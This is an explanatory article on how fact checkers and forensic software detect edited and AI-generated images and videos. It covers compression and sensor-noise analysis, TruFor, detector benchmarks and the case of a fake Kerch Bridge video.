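Milner and colleagues surveyed 72 people at an international fact-checking conference, and about 61% said they used the plugin often or very often. Satisfaction with the assistant averaged 3.56 out of 5. AFP, which helps build the plugin, was among the respondents' main employers, so these users may be more enthusiastic than most journalists.

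The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024) describes an experiment in which 24 US journalists role-played invented breaking-news situations and had to decide whether a video was authentic. They could use DeFake, a detector that the researchers had built. The journalists generally began with traditional methods, such as calling established sources, and turned to the detector when they ran into obstacles or were short of time. They checked more thoroughly when a video had high political or social stakes.

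A few journalists relied on the detector too much, especially when it agreed with their first impression. This is a drawback of using forensic software last. By then, journalists probably have an opinion, and they may scrutinize a score less if it confirms that opinion than if it contradicts it.

German and Ukrainian fact checkers interviewed for *From Trust to Truth* (2025) had the impression that human analysts recognised deepfakes better and faster than AI tools did. Most of their teams still used detection tools. The fact checkers expected the work to get harder as the technology improved.

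### The Kerch Bridge video

At about 5:38 a.m. on 16 November 2026, a Ukrainian drone reportedly hit one of the arches of the Kerch Bridge. Later that day, the Instagram account @suetanews posted a video of a badly damaged bridge. The account wrote in a Ukrainian caption that traffic was completely blocked, the road surface was significantly damaged in at least two places, and the arch over the shipping passage was deformed.

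The US fact-checking site Lead Stories concluded in *FAKE Video From 'SUETA' Shows Damage To Kerch Strait Bridge* (2026) that a video showing damage to the bridge was AI-generated. It saved the post containing the video in the Wayback Machine and ran the video through two tools. Hive's detector rated it 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. Google's SynthID Detector found Google's invisible watermark, which meant that someone had made or edited the video with Google's AI.

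Lead Stories then compared the video with an Associated Press photograph of the bridge. The real crossing has separate road and rail bridges side by side. In the video, the bridge on the right had the wrong shape and seemed to carry cars instead of trains. The damage also changed from one scene to the next.

The comparison with the photograph is especially useful because it doesn't depend on trusting either tool, and any reader can repeat it. The comparison also makes it unlikely that someone only retouched real footage with Google's AI, because retouched footage would not show a road where the railway should be.

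Lead Stories also searched Google News and Yahoo News and found no established outlet showing the video or the same damage. This search was the weakest part of the check because its terms included "Sueta", the name of the account, so it could easily have missed reports of the damage that didn't mention the account.

All of this is evidence about the file. Whether the caption was true depends on what had happened to the bridge, and the best evidence of that came from other sources. *Russia’s Prized Kerch Bridge Struck In Ukrainian Drone Onslaught* (Newdick, 2026) used official statements, footage from Russian television and a satellite image from the company Vantor.

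| The caption's claim | Evidence about the bridge on 16 November |
|---|---|
| Traffic was completely blocked | True for much of the day. By the afternoon, Russian media reported that cars could cross in one direction at a time. |
| The road had significant damage in at least two places | Uncertain. The satellite image showed damage around the arch and dark marks at the other end of the span, which may have been unrelated. |
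| The arch was deformed | True. The television footage showed it visibly deformed, and the satellite image was consistent with that. |

The fake video had a largely accurate caption, much as the AI picture of Maduro accompanied news of a real capture. The Russian broadcaster reportedly removed its own footage later, which shows why journalists save such material immediately.

The Kerch Bridge was hit again that night. Altman (2026), in *Kerch Bridge Struck For The Second Time In Less Than 24 Hours*, described a clip in which the bridge seemed to lose its shape, but the picture was too poor for him to tell whether it was authentic. Better evidence arrived within days. Cole (2026), in *Videos show Putin's prized bridge in flames as Russia vows to rebuild*, reported that accounts were sharing views of the strike from different angles. Altman and Trevithick (2026), in *Impacts Of Latest Neptune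 Missile Strike On Kerch Bridge*, described a satellite image of 19 November showing that about 225 metres of the road bridge had collapsed.

The passenger's video fits the measured gap of 225 metres. Meduza noted that the train took almost 30 seconds to pass the gap, which implies a speed of about 27 kilometres an hour. That is believable for a train on a railway bridge beside a collapsed road.

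*Crimea bridge strike* (Bahl, 2026), a France 24 report from 18 November, said that AI videos of a collapsed bridge were also spreading. The claim "part of the road bridge has collapsed" was true by that date but had been false on the afternoon of the 16th, so a checker has to date the claim as well as the footage. An AI video of a collapse would have been fake on both days.

### Less footage and higher costs

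Many recent events have not produced as much material to compare as the Kerch strikes did. Alison Killing of the Financial Times told CJR that investigators used to have large amounts of footage of individual incidents in Syria and Ukraine, but have had far less from Iran and Gaza. One reason she gave is that people who want to commit abuses have learned how dangerous video can be to them. Having fewer recordings makes it harder to check one against another. Satellite images have become scarcer too, since the company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily pictures of the Middle East in April 2026.

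Costs are also rising. Manisha Ganguly of the Guardian said that she once needed only a laptop, a phone and perhaps a camera, but that the work now requires very expensive software. Emily Tripp, who runs the monitoring group Airwars, said nonprofits compete with the New York Times, which can buy the best satellite imagery. Browne expects shrinking budgets to be a major problem, especially for smaller newsrooms, because investigations take time and skill.

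Poynter is more optimistic and tells local newsrooms that they can start without a six-figure budget. Both views are reasonable, because some checks take much more work than others. Lead Stories could check the Kerch video with online detectors, a news photograph and two search engines, but working out who bombed a building may take specialists weeks. Imogen Piper of the Washington Post argued that investigators should not spend their time debunking every viral AI video.

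AI can save some labour. The New York Times used a model to search satellite images for craters when it investigated Israeli bombing in parts of southern Gaza designated as safe for civilians. It found more than 500 craters consistent with 2,000-pound bombs. A reporter still checked each one to make sure it was not an old crater or a water tower.

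## How software finds editing and AI generation in a still image

Forensic software examines the picture file itself. A camera's sensor and its compression settings leave regular patterns across a whole photo, and an edit usually disturbs them in one area. AI generators leave patterns of their own. Software can often find these traces in a clean file, but fact checkers mostly work with copies that platforms have shrunk and compressed again, which makes the traces harder to find.

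*Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Verification* (Sarris, Tsabouraki and colleagues, 2025) describes three main kinds of tampering. Splicing copies part of one picture into another. In a well-known case from 2004, someone cut the actress Jane Fonda from a 1972 photo and placed her beside the politician John Kerry. Copy-move duplicates something within the same picture. Inpainting removes an area and fills the gap, now often with AI.

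### Compression

JPEG, the format of most photos online, divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. It describes each block with 64 numbers, which give the strength of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds each number to a multiple of a fixed step. A larger step makes the file smaller and the picture worse. The file stores each rounded number as a count of steps, so with a step of 5, a value of 10 is stored as 2.

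If someone opens the photo and saves it again with a smaller step, the repeated rounding can leave gaps. Suppose the step was 5 for the original save and 3 for the new one. A value u then ends up as:

stored number = round(5 × round(u ÷ 5) ÷ 3)

After the original save, the value can only be a multiple of 5, which limits what the new save can produce:

| Value after the original save | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
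|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 3 | 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 | 6.67 | 8.33 | 10 |
| Stored number | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

When software saves a JPEG, it divides the values that describe the image by a step size and stores the results as whole numbers. If a photo is saved with a step of 5 and then again with a step of 3, a chart of how often each stored number occurs has empty bins at 1, 4, 6 and 9, and the gaps repeat every five bins. A photo saved only once, with a step of 3, would fill all of them. In real files, a few values can stray into the gaps, for example because software rounds pixels to whole numbers between saves. *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (2021), which presents a detector called CAT-Net, warns that the patterns vary between real programs.

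People save photos twice for many innocent reasons, so the gaps alone prove nothing. A difference between regions is stronger evidence. Suppose a forger pastes in a figure that never went through the original save, then saves the result with a step of 3. A value of 12 in the background became 10 at the original save and now becomes 3. A value of 12 in the pasted figure becomes 4, a bin that should be empty. One such block could be an accident, but a cluster of them in the shape of a person is hard to explain innocently. *Dual JPEG Compatibility* (2024) describes a method by Lin and colleagues that locates a forgery by separating the blocks in this way.

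A figure cut from another JPEG keeps that image's grid of 8×8-pixel blocks. When it is pasted into a new image, the two grids line up in only one of 64 possible positions, so a misaligned grid is another clue to editing.

The gaps disappear if the new save is coarser than the original. With a step of 3 followed by a step of 5, the values 3 and 6 go into bin 1, 9 and 12 into bin 2, and 15 into bin 3. Some bins are fuller than others, but none is empty. *Deep Multi-scale Discriminative Networks for Double JPEG Compression Forensics* (2019) notes that a lower-quality second save easily conceals the evidence. Platforms often save uploads at a lower quality than the phone did, so this happens to many of the pictures fact checkers receive.

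Error level analysis, a popular test in free online tools, uses compression more crudely. The software saves a new copy of the picture at a known quality, subtracts it from the old one, and brightens the difference. An area that changes more than its surroundings may have a different compression history. But edges, lettering and fine textures also change a lot under compression, so they look bright even in genuine photos, while a clear sky stays dark. People often mistake this brightness for evidence of editing. It is safer to compare similar things, such as one sharp edge with another. Repeated saving evens out the differences, so a uniformly dark result does not show that a photo is authentic.

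### Sensor noise

The pixels of a camera sensor differ slightly in size and in how well they convert light into a signal. Some therefore always record a little too much light and others too little. Fridrich, in *Sensor Defects in Digital Image Forensic*, explains how to use this as a fingerprint, since even two cameras of the same model have unrelated patterns. A simple model of a photo is:

I = I₀ + I₀·K + noise

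Here I₀ is the light from the scene, I is what the camera records, and K is the fingerprint, with one number for each pixel. If K is 0.005 at a pixel where the scene has a brightness of 200, the camera records 201. In a dark area with a brightness of 10, the same pixel is off by only 0.05. In a mid-grey picture from the camera that Fridrich uses as an example, the pattern changes each pixel by less than one of the 256 brightness levels on average, which is too little for anyone to see.

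An analyst estimates K from several photos taken with the same camera. Software smooths each photo to remove its noise and subtracts the smooth version from the original, leaving a residual W that contains mostly noise. The estimate for each pixel combines the residuals from d photos:

K̂ = (I₁W₁ + I₂W₂ + … + I_dW_d) ÷ (I₁² + I₂² + … + I_d²)

If a pixel has brightnesses of 100, 200 and 150 in three photos, with residuals of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6, the estimate of the pattern at that pixel is 340 ÷ 72,500, or about 0.0047. Bright photos count for more because they show the pattern more strongly. In practice, three photos are too few because random noise would hide the pattern. Fridrich says as few as 20 ordinary photos can be enough, or about half as many if they show a bright, cloudy sky out of focus.

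To test a suspect picture, the analyst extracts its residual W and calculates the pattern that the camera should have left, P = I·K̂. The correlation between them is:

corr(W, P) = Σ(W − W̄)(P − P̄) ÷ √(Σ(W − W̄)² × Σ(P − P̄)²)

The bars mark averages, and the sums run over all pixels. The result is close to zero for an unrelated camera and clearly positive for the right one. The analyst can repeat the test on small areas. If the fingerprint is present everywhere except on one person's face, someone may have replaced the face. The test can also expose copy-move, because the duplicated area keeps the fingerprint of its original position.

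An area can match weakly even if it is genuine. Very dark areas contain almost none of the pattern, and overexposed areas lose it. Detailed textures leave so much of the scene in the residual that the pattern is hard to detect. The analyst therefore has to compare the result with the match expected from a genuine area of similar brightness and texture.

The method requires other photos from the same camera, so it is impractical for most viral pictures, whose source is unknown. It is more useful when a journalist has already found the photographer, who can supply more photos from the same phone. A forger could also copy one camera's fingerprint into a picture taken with another, and Fridrich discusses countermeasures to this.

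### Copied regions, shadows and perspective

Software detects copy-move edits by comparing small areas of a picture and looking for groups that match after a shift, a rotation or a change of size. A single match means little in a photo of a brick wall or a row of identical windows. Matches are better evidence when they include details that rarely repeat by chance, such as the folds of a coat or the arrangement of faces in a crowd. The method is usually used to find copies made to enlarge a crowd or hide an object, and it finds nothing if the added material came from outside the picture.

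In *A Survey of Image Forgery Detection*, Farid sorts forensic techniques into five families by what they examine: pixels, file formats, traces of the camera, the physics of light, or geometry. Tests of light and geometry depend on the pictured scene rather than on faint signals in the file.

The shadow test described earlier works on any picture with a single light source and clear shadows. The checker draws a line from the tip of each shadow through the top of the object that cast it, and the lines should all meet at one point. The test needs at least three shadows, because any two lines meet somewhere unless they are parallel. If the line for a suspicious figure passes far from the point where two other lines meet, someone may have added the figure. The equivalent test for perspective extends edges that are parallel in the real scene, such as those of window frames or floor tiles. These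 lines should also meet at one point, so the checker again needs at least three.

A person usually has to choose the points by hand. If a shadow is 50 pixels long and the checker misplaces its tip by two pixels, the line can turn by more than two degrees, which moves it by about 80 pixels at a distance of 2,000 pixels. A line that misses the expected point by a small distance is therefore not evidence of forgery. These tests also require that the relevant edges are parallel in the real scene, and many scenes contain no usable lines or shadows.

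### TruFor

Newer tools learn from examples how to combine many of these clues. *TruFor* (Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that is still a standard comparison for tools that find local edits. It starts with the picture and a map, called Noiseprint++, of the faint traces left by the camera and by processing.

They trained the network that makes this map on 24,757 unedited photos from 1,475 camera models. During training they resized, compressed and changed the brightness and contrast of the photos in 512 possible combinations. The network learned to give similar results for small patches that shared a camera model, a position in the frame and an editing history, and different results for patches that did not. Training required no forged images. Unlike Fridrich's method, the network needs no other photos from the camera that took the suspect picture, because it looks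 for inconsistencies within one image.

Another network takes both the picture and its Noiseprint++ as input. Guillaro and colleagues trained it on altered images with known edited areas. It gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that someone altered it. Journalists see these values as a map, often as bright areas over the photo.

Genuine photos can also contain areas with unusual statistics, so TruFor produces a second map that estimates how far to trust the first. In training, the target for this confidence map at each pixel was:

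confidence = (1 − g)(1 − a) + g·a

Here g is 1 for an altered pixel and 0 for a genuine one, and a is the pixel's value in the altered-region map. If that map gives a pixel 0.9, the target is 0.9 if the pixel was altered and 0.1 if it is genuine. Training on these targets lowers the confidence map's values where false alarms tend to occur.

Finally, the software calculates the average, mean square, maximum and minimum of the altered-region map, giving less weight to pixels with low confidence. It also calculates the same four statistics for the confidence map, and a small classifier combines the eight numbers into one score for the whole image.

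This last step matters because even a genuine photo can have one bright spot on its map. In one experiment, Guillaro and colleagues used the brightest point as the overall score. A randomly chosen forgery scored higher than a randomly chosen genuine photo 97.4% of the time (an AUC of 0.974). But accuracy was only 50.5%, because the genuine photos also scored above the cut-off. With the full method, accuracy was 90.5%. Guillaro and colleagues advise users to look at the map only if the overall score indicates a forgery, since the map of a genuine photo shows only random anomalies.

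On seven public test sets, TruFor's balanced accuracy averaged 78.1%. This measure is the average of the share of forgeries caught and the share of genuine pictures accepted. To measure localisation, they used the F1 score, which combines the share of marked pixels that were really altered with the share of altered pixels that the software marked. It runs from 0 to 1. The results after uploading the pictures to social platforms varied a great deal:

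| Test set | Original files | After Facebook | After WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA v1 (splicing and copy-move) | 0.737 | 0.716 | 0.713 |
| DSO-1 (splicing) | 0.930 | 0.685 | 0.465 |
| CocoGlide (AI edits) | 0.523 | 0.460 | 0.461 |

The images in CASIA are small, so the platforms probably didn't need to shrink them. The photos in DSO-1 are much larger, so the drop of half after they were sent through WhatsApp is probably closer to what happens to a picture from a modern phone.

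TruFor cannot detect a wholly generated image because it looks for areas that differ from the rest, and every part of a generated image can come from the same source.

### How detectors recognise generated images

Many generators work on a small grid and then enlarge it. The latent diffusion models behind many popular tools, for example, generate a compressed version of a picture that is eight times smaller in each direction, and a decoder turns it into pixels. Enlargement creates regular relations between neighbouring pixels. The simplest method repeats each pixel, so a row of 10, 14, 13 becomes 10, 10, 14, 14, 13, 13, and every other difference between neighbours is zero. Real decoders use smoother methods, but a weaker version of such a pattern can remain. A detector called NPR looks for it in the relations between nearby pixels. A new generator that enlarges its grid in another way leaves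 a different pattern, and a detector trained on the old one may miss it.

Other detectors convert the image into frequencies, which show how much coarse and fine detail it contains. Generated images can contain regularly repeating patterns, which appear as peaks, and can have too little fine, random detail. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, attribute the missing detail to compression. The decoder produces the image from a compressed version that can hold the picture's content but not random sensor noise, so it can't restore the noise. The peaks and the loss of detail differ between generator families, and a better decoder may lose less, so a cut-off that suits one family can fail on another.

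A third approach starts with a large vision model already trained on a huge collection of images. UnivFD uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. It leaves CLIP unchanged and uses the list of numbers CLIP produces for each image to separate real pictures from fakes. This avoids relying on one narrow pattern. But UnivFD was trained on examples from ProGAN, an old generator, and CLIP mainly describes what a picture contains. When a new generator makes images that resemble ordinary photos in content and style, UnivFD can no longer tell them from real ones.

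DIRE, a method by Wang and colleagues, tests how well a diffusion model can reproduce an image. The software adds noise to the image x step by step, has the model remove it again to produce a reconstruction x′, and measures the difference at each pixel:

DIRE(x) = |x − x′|

One detection method has a diffusion model reconstruct an image, then compares the copy with the original. The model should reproduce a generated image more closely than a photo, because the generated image is closer to what such models make. A classifier learns to tell the two patterns of error apart. The results depend on which model does the reconstruction. A picture from a very different generator can be as hard to reproduce as a photo, while a genuine photo of an empty sky may be easy.

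The training data cause further problems. If most of the real images are JPEG photos and the generated ones come straight from a generator, a detector can score well by recognising JPEG compression. Nebioglu and colleagues cite work by Grommelt and colleagues that found such biases in both compression and image size. Sagar and colleagues describe research showing that many detectors learn the quirks of particular generators and do much worse on images from new generators.

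*TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 detectors on photos that AI models had regenerated while changing one area. The models were Stable Diffusion 2 (2022), SDXL (2023) and three versions of FLUX.1 (2024). The table gives AUC for some detectors on edits to objects in the photos.

| Detector | What it uses | Stable Diffusion 2 | SDXL | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | Relations between nearby pixels | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.44–0.49 |
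| FreqDetect | Frequencies | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.37–0.39 |
| UnivFD | CLIP features | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.58–0.69 |
| DIRE | Reconstruction error | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.48–0.49 |
| B-Free | Matched real and reconstructed training images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85–0.88 |
| PatchCraft | Texture differences between patches | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92–0.95 |

An AUC below 0.5, as for FreqDetect on FLUX.1, means that the detector usually gave the genuine photo a more suspicious score than the generated one. The test may be unfair to some of the older methods, which were designed for images generated from scratch. UnivFD and B-Free are the clearest examples of poor transfer, since both worked well on the older models but worse on FLUX.1. PatchCraft's scores fell only slightly, even though its training images also came from ProGAN. All of these generators are old by the standards of late 2026.

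### Small AI edits in real photos

AI editing tools let people select part of a photo and describe what should appear there. The model may regenerate the entire photo while changing only the selected part in a way that people would notice. Some tools, including Adobe's Firefly, instead return the original photo with a new patch in it. Mareen and colleagues found that these kinds of edit defeat different software:

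| Software | New patch in the original photo | Whole photo regenerated |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net, locating the edit (F1) | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| TruFor, locating the edit (F1) | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Whole-image detectors | Consistently fail | Good ones flag most images but can't locate the edit |

CAT-Net uses compression history to locate edits. A new patch has a different history from the photo around it, but when an AI tool regenerates the whole image, it replaces every pixel and removes that difference. Fact checkers seldom know which tool a forger used, so it makes sense to run both a localisation tool and a whole-image detector. The picture may still contain an edit even if neither finds anything.

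Further training helps with regenerated photos, within limits. Mareen and colleagues trained a localisation method called MMFusion on examples from all the model families, and its average F1 score rose from 0.13 to 0.74. When they trained it only on object edits by FLUX.1, it scored between 0.78 and 0.89 on similar FLUX.1 edits but 0.10 on those by Stable Diffusion 2. After retraining, a version of TruFor also tended to mark prominent objects. In one picture, it marked an unedited tennis racket instead of the altered area, a box in the background that included part of a sign.

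Whole-image detectors struggle with small edits partly because the edited area is such a small share of what they analyze. Suppose someone changes a 200 × 200 pixel face in a 2,000 × 2,000 pixel photo. The face is 1% of the picture. If a detector shrinks the photo to 336 × 336 pixels, the face becomes about 34 pixels wide, and the other 99% of the picture is evidence of a genuine photo. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) found that such detectors did especially well when the edit covered more than half of the image but struggled when it covered less than a fifth. Many edits that change the meaning of a news photo, such as replacing the badge on a uniform, are far smaller than that.

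Nebioglu and colleagues found that most of the detectors they tested responded mainly to a faint change across the whole image, rather than to the new content. This change comes from the generator's autoencoder, the part that compresses and restores a picture. When the change was missing outside the edited area, the performance of most detectors fell towards chance, although the AI-made content was still there.

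The same reliance on the autoencoder also causes false positives. Nebioglu and colleagues passed genuine photos through an autoencoder without editing anything, and one detector flagged 91% of them. A detector could also flag a blurry photo of a real event if someone sharpened it with an AI tool.

### Resizing, screenshots and recompression

Most copies of a viral picture have been through several apps. Each step affects the traces differently:

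| Trace | Resizing | Screenshot | Recompression by a platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double compression | Mixes the old blocks together | Starts a new file and often resizes the picture | Hides the gaps if the new quality is lower |
| Sensor noise | Blurs the fingerprint and moves it out of line | Loses the original position and scale | Weakens it, but some can survive |
| Copied areas | Usually still match if they are large | Usually still match | Usually still match |
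| Shadows and perspective | Straight lines stay straight | Straight lines stay straight | Stay intact unless edges become too blurry |
| Upsampling and frequency patterns | Changes their spacing and blurs them | Often resizes them too | Removes fine detail and adds an 8-pixel pattern |
| Features from vision models | Lose small details | May pick up buttons and captions | Usually change less than pixel patterns |
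| Reconstruction error | Alters the detail that the test measures | Can add text and borders | Adds errors unrelated to generation |

Resizing can make AI-generated images harder to detect because it replaces every pixel with a mixture of its neighbours. If a generator leaves a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels, shrinking the image to three quarters of its width changes the interval to 6, and a detector trained on the old interval may miss it. JPEG compression also leaves a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels, so in an image that hasn't been resized, it can hide the generator's pattern or be mistaken for it.

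In the TruFor tests, accuracy fell most when Guillaro and colleagues both resized and recompressed the images. On a set of locally edited web photos, accuracy was 90.5% for the original files, 91.0% after resizing, and 67.5% after resizing and compression.

Fridrich's camera fingerprint can survive ordinary compression, but if the image has been cropped or resized, the analyst must find the right scale and position before testing for a match. A screenshot makes this harder because it may include menus and borders. If someone uses a phone to photograph a fake image on a screen, the new photo has the phone's genuine sensor noise, so finding a camera fingerprint shows that a camera took the photo but doesn't show that its content is real.

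Routine AI enhancement can also weaken the evidence. Mareen and colleagues found that software for increasing a picture's resolution significantly weakened the traces that both localisation tools and whole-image detectors use. Forgers can also remove traces deliberately, so finding none is weak evidence that a picture is authentic.

### Results on circulating images

Many laboratory tests use clean images straight from a generator. Researchers have tried to make harder tests by collecting pictures from social media. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) describes how the makers of WildRF, a set of 5,300 images from Reddit, X and Facebook, searched for hashtags such as #midjourney for AI images and #nofilter for real ones. These pictures have been through real platforms, but people who label their work as AI are generally not trying to deceive anyone. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026)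 instead tests detectors on images from X posts where users had added Community Notes, the platform's crowd-written corrections.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of images that circulated in the news. The team searched news outlets, fact-checking sites and social posts for AI images, and people then checked for evidence about each one, such as an admission by its maker or a copy of the original photo. The set has 600 generated or AI-edited images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The team did not use detectors to choose the images, which would have favoured fakes that detectors already catch.

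They tested 24 systems. Ten were visual detectors of the kind described above, and six were multimodal language models specially trained to find forgeries. The other eight were general-purpose models, such as Gemini and GPT, which received only the image and a request for a verdict and a short reason. The table gives the average for each group.

| Type of system | AI images caught | Genuine photos wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
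|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Specialist language models | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| General-purpose models | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, catching 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the genuine photos. FakeVLM, a specialist model, caught 66.5% but also flagged almost half of the genuine photos, so a flag from it was weak evidence that an image was AI-generated. The test did not include commercial detection services such as Hive. Yu and colleagues turned the general-purpose models' reasoning off or down where they could, so the figures may understate what those models can do.

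All ten visual detectors did worse on the new set than their average on eight other benchmarks. OmniAID's balanced accuracy was 98.6% on WildRF but 62.5% on the new set. A better cut-off would not solve the problem, because AUC, which does not depend on one, fell by 7 to 45 percentage points. The contrast with WildRF suggests that high scores on images people openly share as AI art are a poor guide to performance on fakes presented as news. Low copy quality can't fully explain the drop, because most of the images that were hardest for all three groups were not embedded in screenshots or collages.

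The general-purpose models sometimes recognized AI images by clues other than traces in the pixels. Yu and colleagues tested 126 AI images both as they appeared online, often inside a post, and cropped to the picture alone. Cropping raised the share that visual detectors caught by 5 points, presumably because the picture filled more of the frame, but lowered the share that general-purpose models caught by 12.8 points. In one case, GPT-5.6 rejected a picture of a train because of a visible watermark from OpenAI's video generator Sora, then accepted it after cropping removed the watermark.

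These models also used information about events. Kimi K3 rejected an image of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived that fire. This can be a good reason to doubt a picture, but it is a different kind of evidence from a forensic trace and is less useful for breaking news. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the images, along with articles debunking them, may have been in the models' training data. The models could therefore perform worse on new fakes.

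Combining systems can catch more AI images, but it often doesn't improve overall accuracy. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 AI images that every visual detector missed. But when Yu and colleagues paired visual detectors with general-purpose models and flagged a picture if either one did, balanced accuracy improved for only 35 of the 80 pairs. In the others, the extra false positives cancelled out the benefit. On 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the 24 systems gave the wrong answer, so a picture can be fake even when many tools agree that it is real.

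The hardest cases were local edits. Yu and colleagues had the original photos for 20 of them and counted a system as correct only if it accepted the original and rejected the edit. For 17 of the 20 pairs, most systems accepted both pictures. In one pair, reported by the Chinese outlet Dazhong News, AI had removed two parked vehicles from a photo of a shopfront that someone submitted as proof of having cleared a fire hazard. None of the 24 systems classified both versions correctly.

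## How forged footage is detected

A video contains more evidence for a detector to analyze than a still image does, including hundreds of frames, the changes between them and usually a soundtrack. But small edits can defeat video detectors, just as they defeat image detectors. If someone has altered only three seconds of an hour-long speech, or only the voice, software that assesses the whole file at once can easily miss the change.

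### Four kinds of forged footage

The simplest forgeries use only real footage. An editor can cut out a sentence, put clips in a different order or slow a speaker down, as in the 2019 video of Nancy Pelosi. These edits involve no AI, so an AI detector won't catch them. A cut usually leaves a jump in the picture or the background noise. Slowing 30 seconds of speech to 75% of its speed stretches it to 40 seconds and lowers the voice by about five semitones, unless software corrects the pitch. The slowed video also needs extra frames, so about one in four will be a repeat or a blend of its neighbours. Honest news reports also contain many cuts, so the best evidence that a cut is misleading is the full recording.

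A face swap puts one person's face on another person's head. Sarris and colleagues describe a halo that often appears where the new face blends into the picture. Some detectors look for unnatural blinking or odd reflections in the eyes. All of these clues can be detected only when the face is large and sharp, and better software has probably made them rarer.

In a lip-sync forgery, the person and the setting are real, but software redraws the mouth to fit new words. The words usually come from a cloned voice, which is AI speech that imitates a particular person. The traces of forgery are in the lower face and the soundtrack. Ordinary dubbing also adds new words but leaves the mouth unchanged. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists confusing dubbing with lip-sync forgery among the common mistakes of its trained labellers.

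A wholly generated clip has no join between real and altered areas, but every frame can contain the generator's traces. Objects may also change shape from one moment to the next, as the damage did in the fake Kerch Bridge video. If the maker started from a photograph, as with the Evin Prison video, the opening frame may closely match it while everything afterward is invented.

### Splitting the video and choosing frames

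Analysis usually starts by splitting the video into shots, the continuous stretches between cuts. Software marks a cut where one frame differs sharply from the next. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, split 675 videos into 5,774 clips this way to build the RA-Bench test set. Scoring each shot separately makes sense because a forger can put one generated shot between genuine ones. Splitting also stops later tests from treating an ordinary cut as a fault.

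One minute of video at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames, so many detectors examine only a sample, often 8 or 32 evenly spaced frames. Liang and colleagues tested using four frames spread across the clip and four in a row from the moment of greatest change. This raised the average AUC of five detectors by only about 0.01. But their fakes were a few seconds long and generated almost from start to finish, so nearly any choice of frames would include fake ones. The choice probably matters more when a long video contains a brief forgery.

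Frame-based detectors examine selected frames of a video much as they would still images. This is simple and fast, but it can't reveal a fault that shows only when frames are compared, such as a ring that disappears from a speaker's finger.

### Testing continuity between frames

Umur, Güşlü and Delibasoglu (2026), in *Detecting Temporally Localized Manipulations in Authentic Video Streams*, tested a method for finding a fake passage inside a real video. A vision model called DINOv3 turns each frame into a list of numbers, and the software measures the distance d between each frame's list and the next one's. It then compares that distance with the others nearby:

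Z = (d − local average) ÷ (local standard deviation + a tiny constant)

The constant only prevents division by zero. In a calm scene, the distance might average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.005. A distance of 0.06 then gives a Z of about 8, which is very unusual. In shaky footage with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the same distance gives a Z of only 0.5. A join is therefore much easier to hide in shaky footage. The software flags a frame only if both Z and the distance itself are high enough. It then marks everything from the earliest flagged frame to the latest as forged.

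Umur and colleagues made 100 test videos by generating a clip from the hundredth frame of a real video and inserting the clip before the real footage resumed. Most of the inserted clips would last about 5 to 11 seconds at 24 frames a second. The method passed 95% of untouched videos, and 83% of what it flagged was forged (its precision). Neither figure measures how many forgeries it missed.

The test may also have been fairly easy. Each fake clip began from a real frame but wasn't constrained to end on one, so there was probably a jump when the real footage returned. Some generators accept both an opening and a closing frame, which would let a forger smooth both joins. Liang and colleagues tried this with the generator Wan 2.2, using language models trained to recognise AI video. On average, the models detected 70.5% of clips made from text alone, 42.7% of those made from a real opening frame,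 and 28.3% of those with a real frame at each end.

Other continuity detectors learn from examples what natural movement looks like. *MARS* (2026) describes one that scores how suspicious each frame is. To test it, the researchers replaced 16 or 32 frames of a 64-frame real clip with frames from a manipulated version of the same footage. The most suspicious frame was inside the forged passage 93.3% of the time, compared with 37.5% for guessing. Ranking all the forged frames above the real ones was harder. The fakes came from FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of face manipulations, so the result may not hold for current generators.

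### Comparing mouths with speech

People close their lips to say "p", "b" or "m". If the soundtrack contains a clear "b" while the speaker's mouth is open, someone may have changed the picture or the sound. Software makes the same comparison for many sounds at once. The detector in *AuViRe* (2025) reconstructs one track's speech features from the other track, such as lip movements from sound. The reconstruction should be worse where the two tracks don't match.

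A mismatch between speech and lip movements can also have innocent causes. Dubbing causes a mismatch throughout the video, and a faulty upload can delay the sound by a constant amount. A checker can test for a delay by shifting the soundtrack. If one shift makes every word fit, the problem is probably technical.

*AuViRe* compares lip movements with speech, so it first checks that the file has both picture and sound and that someone is speaking whose face is large enough in the frame. On real videos from the web, the detector often produced short, scattered false alarms, which the researchers attribute partly to compression and noisy audio. A few brief flags in a long speech are therefore weak evidence of forgery.

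*Detecting Lip-Syncing Deepfakes* (2025) looks for the altered part of a speech by dividing the video into one-second segments and scoring each one. Every frame receives its segment's score, so the method cannot locate the start of a forgery more precisely than to within one second. *Audio-Visual Deepfake Detection With Local Temporal Inconsistencies* (2025) trains its detector to catch brief edits by replacing short stretches of recordings with material from other clips.

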